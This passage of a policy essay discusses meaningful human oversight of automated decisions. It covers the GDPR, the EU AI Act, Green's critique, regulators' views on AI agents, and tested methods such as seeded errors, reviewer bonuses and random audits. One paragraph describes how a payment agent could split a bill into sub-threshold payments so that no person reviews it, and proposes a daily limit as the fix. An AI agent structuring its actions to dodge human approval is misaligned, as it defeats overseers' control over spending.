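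Much of this advice is not binding. The EDPS states that its report offers no legal interpretation. *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that several organisations responding to the Dutch consultation asked what legal status the guidelines would have. The Dutch authority published them in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). Courts can be more definite, as in an Austrian ruling, cited by the Dutch authority, that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

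### The EU AI Act

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, courts and regulators look at whether a person took part in a decision that has already been made. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, requiring companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest requirement because a reviewer can know about the bias and still accept a wrong answer. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority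 and support.

The Act has a stricter rule for identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. Separate verification is a better check than a second signature, but two people comparing the same poor photograph may still make the same mistake.

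AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the Act's high-risk list, except those used to detect financial fraud. A bank may therefore have to meet Article 14 for its loan model but not for its fraud model, even if both send uncertain cases to the same office. The exception doesn't affect the GDPR, so a customer who loses an account because of a fraud score may still be able to rely on its Article 22.

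The two laws also cover different technology. The preamble to the AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Michigan's MiDAS, which made tens of thousands of wrong findings, followed fixed logic trees, so a similar European system might fall outside the Act. Article 22 would still apply because it covers automated processing of any kind.

Lenders don't yet have to comply with Article 14. Its duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

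### Green's objection to oversight rules

All these rules assume that people can review automated decisions properly if organisations give them the right conditions. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that prescribed human oversight. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some emphasised that officials could depart from the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

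Green's first objection is that the evidence doesn't support these policies, because people mostly can't perform the oversight required of them. The second is that the policies make matters worse because they help flawed algorithms look legitimate. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, it can blame that official, even though someone else chose the software and set the workload.

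The EDPS accepts much of the second objection. It warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its mistakes. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. The system's providers relied on doctors to notice these errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge its recommendations.

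The first objection is too broad if it means that review never works. The suppliers who adjusted recommended credit limits used information the model lacked, and late payments fell. But Green's policy proposal depends only on the weaker claim that nobody should assume a particular kind of review works. The face-matching experiments, in which people made a more accurate system's results worse, are enough to support that claim.

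Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with their approval.

Large organisations could often collect this evidence, though it would take some effort. If reviewers catch about half the errors, estimating their catch rate to within ten percentage points requires about 100 wrong decisions. An agency whose system is wrong 1% of the time would need about 10,000 reviewed cases with known answers. In the merchant's review band, where 15% of orders are fraudulent, about 670 would be enough. An agency could use old cases, as the researchers did with the merchant's orders, or a smaller set with seeded cases.

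The proposal favours existing procedures, even though they may never have passed a similar test. At the US car lender, for example, the machine outperformed the underwriters. If a public agency's officials make many mistakes on their own, waiting for proof that a new system works also harms people. A fairer test would compare the proposed combination of person and machine with both the machine alone and the current procedure.

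A trial may also overstate how well people will perform later, when they are busier and nobody is watching. Approval before launch would therefore need to be followed by regular testing.

### Accountability, appeals and dignity

Besides helping to find errors, requiring human involvement can make someone answerable for a decision, give the person affected a way to challenge it, and ensure that someone has considered that person's circumstances.

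Accountability is a weak reason for having someone confirm every decision. A bank's head of lending can be responsible for all the refusals a model issues without reading any of them, just as a factory manager is responsible for faulty products. Responsibility should belong to someone who can change the model, the staffing or the thresholds, which a junior reviewer usually can't do. The Dutch authority notes that Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, warned at a 2024 event that reviewers can take the blame for harm caused by bad design or by the decision to use an algorithm.

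The case for human appeals is stronger. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants and 1% of them appeal. Spending one minute on each refusal would take about 167 hours. The same time would allow 100 minutes for each appeal. The reviewer could also hear from the applicant and obtain new documents.

Appeals work only if people know about the decision, understand it and can respond in time, which many of Michigan's claimants could not do. European law has become stricter about explanations. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that companies must explain intelligibly the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

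The argument from dignity is that a process that cannot use anything outside its data should not make important decisions about people. The Dutch authority suggests that human discretion may protect dignity, because a person can consider circumstances that don't fit a form. It also acknowledges that people bring prejudices that an algorithm may not have.

This argument doesn't justify routine approval. If a reviewer approves a refusal without reading it, the applicant has received no more consideration than if software had openly refused them, and may wrongly believe that someone thought about the case. Openly automating the decision and offering a good appeal would arguably treat the applicant with more respect.

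### Financial regulators look beyond individual outputs

Executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which sets global financial standards, have warned that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to a May 2026 report (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). They thought it was more important to retain overall accountability. Financial firms, they said, should make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before the technology arrived.

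Firms had raised similar doubts at roundtables in late 2025. According to the Bank of England's summary (2026), participants said AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, challenge the idea of keeping a "human in the loop". Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. Their concern is reasonable because an agent may take many steps before a person sees a result, though these firms would save money if regulators required fewer human checks.

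Other advice that month still favoured human control. In Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026), Bhavi Mehta of the consulting firm Bain warned that banks could face significant regulatory exposure if they lacked control over an AI system or a way to verify its outputs, and those outputs were wrong.

In draft guidance published in June 2026, the FSB kept human approval as one of several forms of oversight, alongside intervention in selected cases, shutdown mechanisms and customer appeals. It described oversight as meaningful when people have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". By including incentives, this standard goes further than a test of authority and competence. The FSB suggested performance measures that reward the quality of reviewers' decisions.

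The draft also advised firms to investigate when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. This is a sensible use of the override rate, which can't replace an investigation.

For agents that move money, the draft proposed human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value. This adapts the maker-checker rule to transactions that a machine enters. The FSB's final guidance, published in October, called for clear, risk-based triggers for human approval and more intensive oversight of riskier uses, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat agents as "synthetic employees", warning that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

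Human review triggered only by the size of each payment would be easy to get around, even unintentionally. If an agent needed approval for payments above $10,000 and split a $198,000 bill into 20 payments of $9,900, no person would see any of them. A second limit on the agent's total daily payments would bring the bill to someone's attention.

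## Tests of ways to keep human review effective

The Financial Stability Board wants reviewers to have an incentive to intervene, but it is less clear which incentives or working methods keep people checking. Researchers have proposed several but tested few on people. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, in which the researcher decides in advance how many errors the simulated reviewers will find. Researchers can use simulations to compare ways of organising the work, but not to show that people would do it well.

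### Seeded cases

Weapons and bombs are rare in passengers' bags, so many airports routinely use seeded cases, adding stored X-ray images of threats to some of the bag images that screeners see. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require this practice, called threat image projection. Airports use it to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

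The case for using added threats to measure a screener's catch rate is stronger than the case for using them to raise it. Measuring the rate only requires knowing which images contain an added threat, while showing that the added threats raise it requires a comparison with similar screeners who don't see them. The best support for such an improvement is the experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in which bursts of frequent targets raised both detection and false alarms.

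The measurement can still be wrong because some projected images look unrealistic, as Riz à Porta and colleagues note. If a screener recognises a quarter of the projected images as fakes on sight and catches half of the rest, the measured catch rate will be 62.5%, although the screener finds only 50% of realistic threats.

Seeding also makes errors more common in the review queue. If 1% of a bank's decisions are wrong and the bank adds five seeded errors to every 100 cases, errors make up almost 6% of the queue. That increase alone may raise the catch rate, which could fall again if the bank stops seeding.

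Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers a bonus for each seeded error they correct. The employer replaces the machine's output with a wrong answer in a random share ρ of cases. Reviewers can't tell which cases these are, so they have a reason to check all of them. If a check costs the reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, a bonus of b dollars makes checking worthwhile when:

0.8 × ρ × b ≥ 1

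With 5% of cases seeded, the bonus must be at least $25. The employer pays it in 4% of cases, for an average of $1 per case. The required bonus doesn't depend on the machine's own error rate, so it doesn't have to grow as the machine improves.

An employer can create seeded errors by altering the machine's output or by reusing real mistakes that someone has already corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce in large numbers but may look artificial. Real mistakes are more convincing, but a very accurate machine makes few of them. Yin and colleagues tested the payment scheme only on simulated workers who respond to the bonus exactly as the theory predicts.

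Adding 5% to the online merchant's review band would take its analysts only about an hour per 10,000 orders. A bank that seeds a live payment queue must also make sure it never sends a seeded payment, even if the reviewer approves it.

### Recording a judgement first

Another remedy is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document evaluation tool that does this, then shows the two evaluations side by side and highlights the differences.

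Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In the face-matching experiment by Hua, Hancock and Carragher, participants answered first and still sometimes gave up correct answers when the system was wrong, so this step doesn't always stop people from deferring to a machine. Because all the participants answered first, the experiment can't show whether they would have deferred more often without it.

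A reviewer's initial answer is worth recording even if it doesn't change the final decision. An organisation can use it to count how often seeing the machine's answer led reviewers to correct a mistake and how often it led them to replace a correct judgement with a wrong one. An ordinary approval log doesn't show whether a reviewer changed their answer or agreed with the machine from the start.

The merchant's analysts took about six seconds longer to read a case without the score, which adds about two and a half hours over the whole review band. If analysts also escalated as often as they did without the score, the extra time would be about 11 hours. The merchant could limit the extra time by asking for a first judgement in a random tenth of cases.

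### Paying people to work out their own answer

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested a payment scheme on 180 people. Their theory starts with someone who can accept an AI's answer or make the effort to find their own. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and the effort costs λ. Accepting pays at least as well when:

P(AI) ≥ P(person) − λ/(γ + β)

If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs 4 pence and the effort of working out an answer is worth 2 pence, it pays to accept the AI's answer even when it is up to 20 percentage points less likely to be right than the person's own. A bonus of λ/P(person) for each correct answer that people work out themselves removes this gap, where λ is the value of the effort and P(person) is the person's probability of being right. For someone who is right 80% of the time, the bonus would be 2.5 pence.

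In the experiment, participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photos into 16 categories. They saw the AI's answer and confidence level, and could accept the answer or go to another screen to choose for themselves. Each of the three pay schemes had 60 participants and the same maximum reward of £1.80.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every photo | Bonus only when the AI was less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
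| Pay for any correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra pay for choosing the correct answer themselves | None | 3p | 6p |
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photos completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but overall accuracy barely changed. The targeted bonus helped most on photos that people usually judge better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%.

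Holstein and colleagues report the overall gain of one percentage point as highly significant, but it is hard to see how a gain of only 0.09 standard deviations could be. With 60 people in each group, a difference would have to be about 0.36 standard deviations to reach the usual 5% threshold in an ordinary t-test. The fall in acceptance, which was 1.34 standard deviations with the targeted bonus, is much more convincing.

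Participants with the targeted bonus were more accurate but also slower. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photos completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 for those without a bonus. Participants with the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental workload, which seems to explain part of the slowdown.

The bonus rewarded a correct answer even if it matched the AI's, so some participants opened the second screen and copied the AI's answer. Participants chose to answer independently and then gave the same answer as the AI 45% of the time with the bonus on every photo, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with none. Some of these matches were honest agreement, but participants also wrote that they had copied the AI's answer for the money.

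Paying only for correct disagreement would remove the reward for copying, but it would also tempt people to overrule answers that are probably right. Either scheme requires the employer to know the right answer. A merchant never learns the right answer for a declined order, so it would have to base much of the bonus on seeded or old cases with known answers.

### Explanations that point to evidence

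The merchant's fraud analysts grew more confident when they saw which features had influenced a score, but their decisions didn't improve. An explanation may be more useful if the reviewer can check it. *DOCUEVAL* shows the AI's reasoning for each criterion with excerpts from the document and the relevant policy, so a reviewer can check a claim without repeating the whole evaluation.

The saving carries a risk. The AI also selects the excerpts, so a reviewer who reads only those won't notice a contradictory page that the AI overlooked. An organisation could test for this by seeding cases in which the AI's reasoning sounds plausible and the excerpts are genuine, but another page shows the conclusion is wrong.

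### Sending people fewer cases

Learning to defer assigns each case to the model or analyst most likely to decide it correctly, based on records of past decisions. Earlier versions needed every analyst to judge every case. The 2024 method by Alves and colleagues is more practical because it needs only one analyst's decision on each past case. In one simulated scenario, its errors cost about 15% less than those from random assignment. It did no better than random assignment in another scenario, where a missed fraud cost 88 times as much as a false alarm.

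These tests used artificial analysts because real data are scarce. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) said they knew of only two public collections of real decisions suitable for training such a system for a team, one covering 4,374 X-rays and the other 1,471 tweets. They therefore created 50 artificial fraud analysts.

Such a system might send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose error rate would then look worse than everyone else's. Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and show whether anyone's performance had changed.

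Even a well-chosen case gets no review if nobody reaches it in time. *PixSim* simulates Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, where a bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 minutes at night. If no analyst has decided by then, the payment goes through, so an overloaded team approves payments by default.

The simulation compared two rules. A fixed rule sends payments above a certain score to analysts and blocks those above a higher score. A queue-aware rule blocks nothing automatically but raises the score needed for review as the queue grows. The table shows losses as a share of the value of the payments that fraud victims made.

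| Staffing | Fixed rule: alerts that expired | Fixed rule: losses | Queue-aware rule: alerts that expired | Queue-aware rule: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six analysts, scheduled to match demand | 2% | 12% | 1% | 22% |
| The same hours, spread evenly over the day | 52% | 27% | 3% | 27% |
| Three analysts, scheduled to match demand | 77% | 32% | 12% | 31% |

Without any checks, losses were about 78%. Under the fixed rule, scheduling analysts for the busy hours cut losses by more than half compared with spreading the same hours evenly. A bank could try this cheaply, without a better model or more careful analysts.

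In the simulator, analysts are just as accurate with a long queue as with a short one. If real analysts hurry when the queue grows, the table understates the harm from poor scheduling. The loss figures also depend on every bank using the same rule and on fraud being about as easy to detect as in the simulated data, so the comparison between rows is more useful than the exact percentages.

### Random audits that decide what to automate

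Merchants often set their automatic approval threshold once and then leave it alone. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes making each range of scores earn its automation with recent evidence. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Select a fixed share of transactions at random for audit.
2. Use only the audits whose results have arrived.
3. For each possible threshold, count the audits and errors on the automated side and calculate the average age of the evidence.
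4. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate, add an allowance for change since the audits, and permit automation only if the total is within a set limit.
5. Choose the permitted thresholds that automate the most transactions.
6. If the ranges for approval and blocking overlap, keep automatic approval and turn off automatic blocking.
7. Send everything else to people, and count the audits as part of their workload.

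Deng gives an example from a public dataset of online payments, with a limit of 2% fraud among automatic approvals. Of 6,643 audited payments with scores up to 0.0373, 85 (1.28%) were fraudulent. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, below the limit, so the system could automatically approve payments with these scores. That day it approved 2,777 payments and sent 490 to people, who also audited 308 of the approved ones, making 798 reviews for 3,267 payments. Later results showed that 41 of the approved payments (1.48%) were fraudulent.

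The audits in this example were about 15 days old on average, and the allowance for change was zero. If the manager had allowed for fraud rising by 0.01 percentage points a day, the total would have been about 2.06%. The system would then have had to use a lower threshold or send all the payments to people.

Deng proves that old audits and current scores alone can't guarantee today's error rate, because the newest transactions have no results yet. A guarantee also requires an assumption about change. The system automated 84% of the online payments with no allowance for change, but only 5% with an allowance of 0.05 percentage points a day.

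The table gives the results with no allowance for change on three public datasets.

| | Online payments | European card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on fraud among automatic approvals | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Transactions automated | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Transactions that people reviewed, including audits | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Fraud among automatic approvals | 1.38% | 0.013% | 1.93% |

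More auditing can reduce the total amount of human review. In a separate comparison on the online payments, people reviewed 27.0% of transactions at an audit rate of 5%, but 23.2% at a rate of 10%, because the extra evidence allowed more automation. At a rate of 30%, the audits themselves raised the share to 37.6%.

The method doesn't always save work either. A simpler policy, which set its thresholds from earlier audits and never changed them, needed less review on the card payments (29.1%) and the Bitcoin transactions (39.4%). It also kept average fraud below the limits. Deng's method is better seen as a safeguard against change that requires extra reviews.

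The review workload can also be uneven. People reviewed 46% of card payments on average, but in at least one period in twenty the system sent them every payment. A team staffed for the average would then have to rush or let cases wait. The method also limits the number of frauds but not their value. Among the automatically approved card payments, fraud's share of the total value was about three times its share of the number of payments.

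Deng simulated the audits using the datasets' recorded answers, so every audit was correct. If the auditors missed half the frauds, as the merchant's analysts did, a measured fraud rate of 1.28% would mean a true rate of about 2.6%, above the limit. A company using this method would therefore need to base its audits on better evidence, such as later chargebacks or a call to the customer, than an analyst's first reading.

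### Checking flagged cases first

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated ways of finding mistakes in US food benefits before states pay them. From October 2027, a state whose payment error rate is 6% or more must pay part of the cost of the benefits. States can have an experienced employee recheck cases before payment, but they don't have enough staff to recheck them all.

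One approach ranks cases by risk of error and has staff search the riskiest. Another uses a language model to flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match a payslip. In the combined approach, staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

Of the 27 states and districts that started at 6% or more, the combined approach brought 26 below the threshold, risk ranking brought 25, and flags alone brought 19. Risk ranking typically cost about seven times as much as the combined approach in the 25 places where both succeeded.

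The simulation's assumptions explain much of this advantage. A flag takes five minutes to check, 80% of flags are right, and reviewers correct 80% of the errors that the flags identify, so each corrected error takes about eight minutes on average. Searching one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of finding an error if there is one. If one in ten of those parts contained an error, each correction would take an average of 200 minutes.

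Chohlas-Wood varied these figures, and the combined approach still cost less than risk ranking in most places. But this was a simulation with no real reviewers. It also assumes that reviewers never change a benefit that was already right, although a wrong flag could lead them to do so.

Flags can also draw attention away from other errors. A language model can't flag income that an applicant never mentioned, and in the combined approach reviewers don't search flagged cases for anything else. This is one reason Washington, DC stayed above the threshold. It needed to remove 57% of the money paid in error to avoid the penalty, and the combined approach removed 55%.

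Neither the flags nor the risk ranking can show how many errors remain in cases that look safe. States can find out because federal rules already require them to audit a random sample of cases every month. Auditors interview recipients again and collect new information, so they can find errors that aren't visible in the file. A bank that reviews only flagged cases would need a similar sample.

### How many seeded cases to use

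Suppose each reviewer at a bank reviews 100 machine decisions a day, 1% of the decisions are wrong, and reviewers normally catch 80% of the wrong ones. The bank wants to know if a reviewer's catch rate falls to 50%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants at least a 90% chance of detecting the fall.

If the reviewer catches each seeded error independently and with the same probability, the number caught follows a binomial distribution. The smallest test that meets both conditions uses 21 seeded errors and raises an alarm if the reviewer catches 13 or fewer. A reviewer who still catches 80% of errors has a 4.3% chance of triggering the alarm, and one who has fallen to 50% has a 90.5% chance.

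Adding one seeded case per working day would supply 21 in about a month and increase the workload by 1%. The reviewer would also see about 21 real errors in that time, but the bank could use them only if it knew the right answers to all 2,100 cases. The table lists the numbers for other changes, with the same limits on mistakes.

| Fall in the catch rate | Seeded cases needed | Ordinary cases with as many errors |
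|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 0% | 2 | 200 |
| From 80% to 50% | 21 | 2,100 |
| From 80% to 70% | About 160 | About 16,000 |

A few seeded cases are enough to catch someone who approves everything unread, but detecting a small decline takes many more. Each reviewer needs a separate test, because if one member of a team of seven stopped checking and the others kept catching 80% of the seeded cases, the team's average would still be about 69%.

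Repeated testing produces false alarms. In a team of ten reviewers who all still catch 80%, there is a 36% chance each month that at least one will trigger the alarm. The bank should give any reviewer who triggers it a second batch of 21 cases before drawing conclusions. A reviewer who still catches 80% would fail both batches about once in 500 attempts, while one who has fallen to 50% would fail both 82% of the time.

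The seeded cases must be about equally difficult from month to month, or a harder batch will look like a decline in the reviewer's performance. The correct answers should come from evidence independent of the machine, such as a customer's confirmation. Otherwise the test could repeat the mistake in Michigan, where the agency's own rule was wrong.

A reviewer could pass by rejecting everything, so the bank must also measure false overrides. It can do this by having a second person recheck every decision the reviewer changes. With a false override rate of 2%, the reviewer would change about 59 of the 2,100 ordinary decisions in a month, 17 of them correctly and 42 wrongly.
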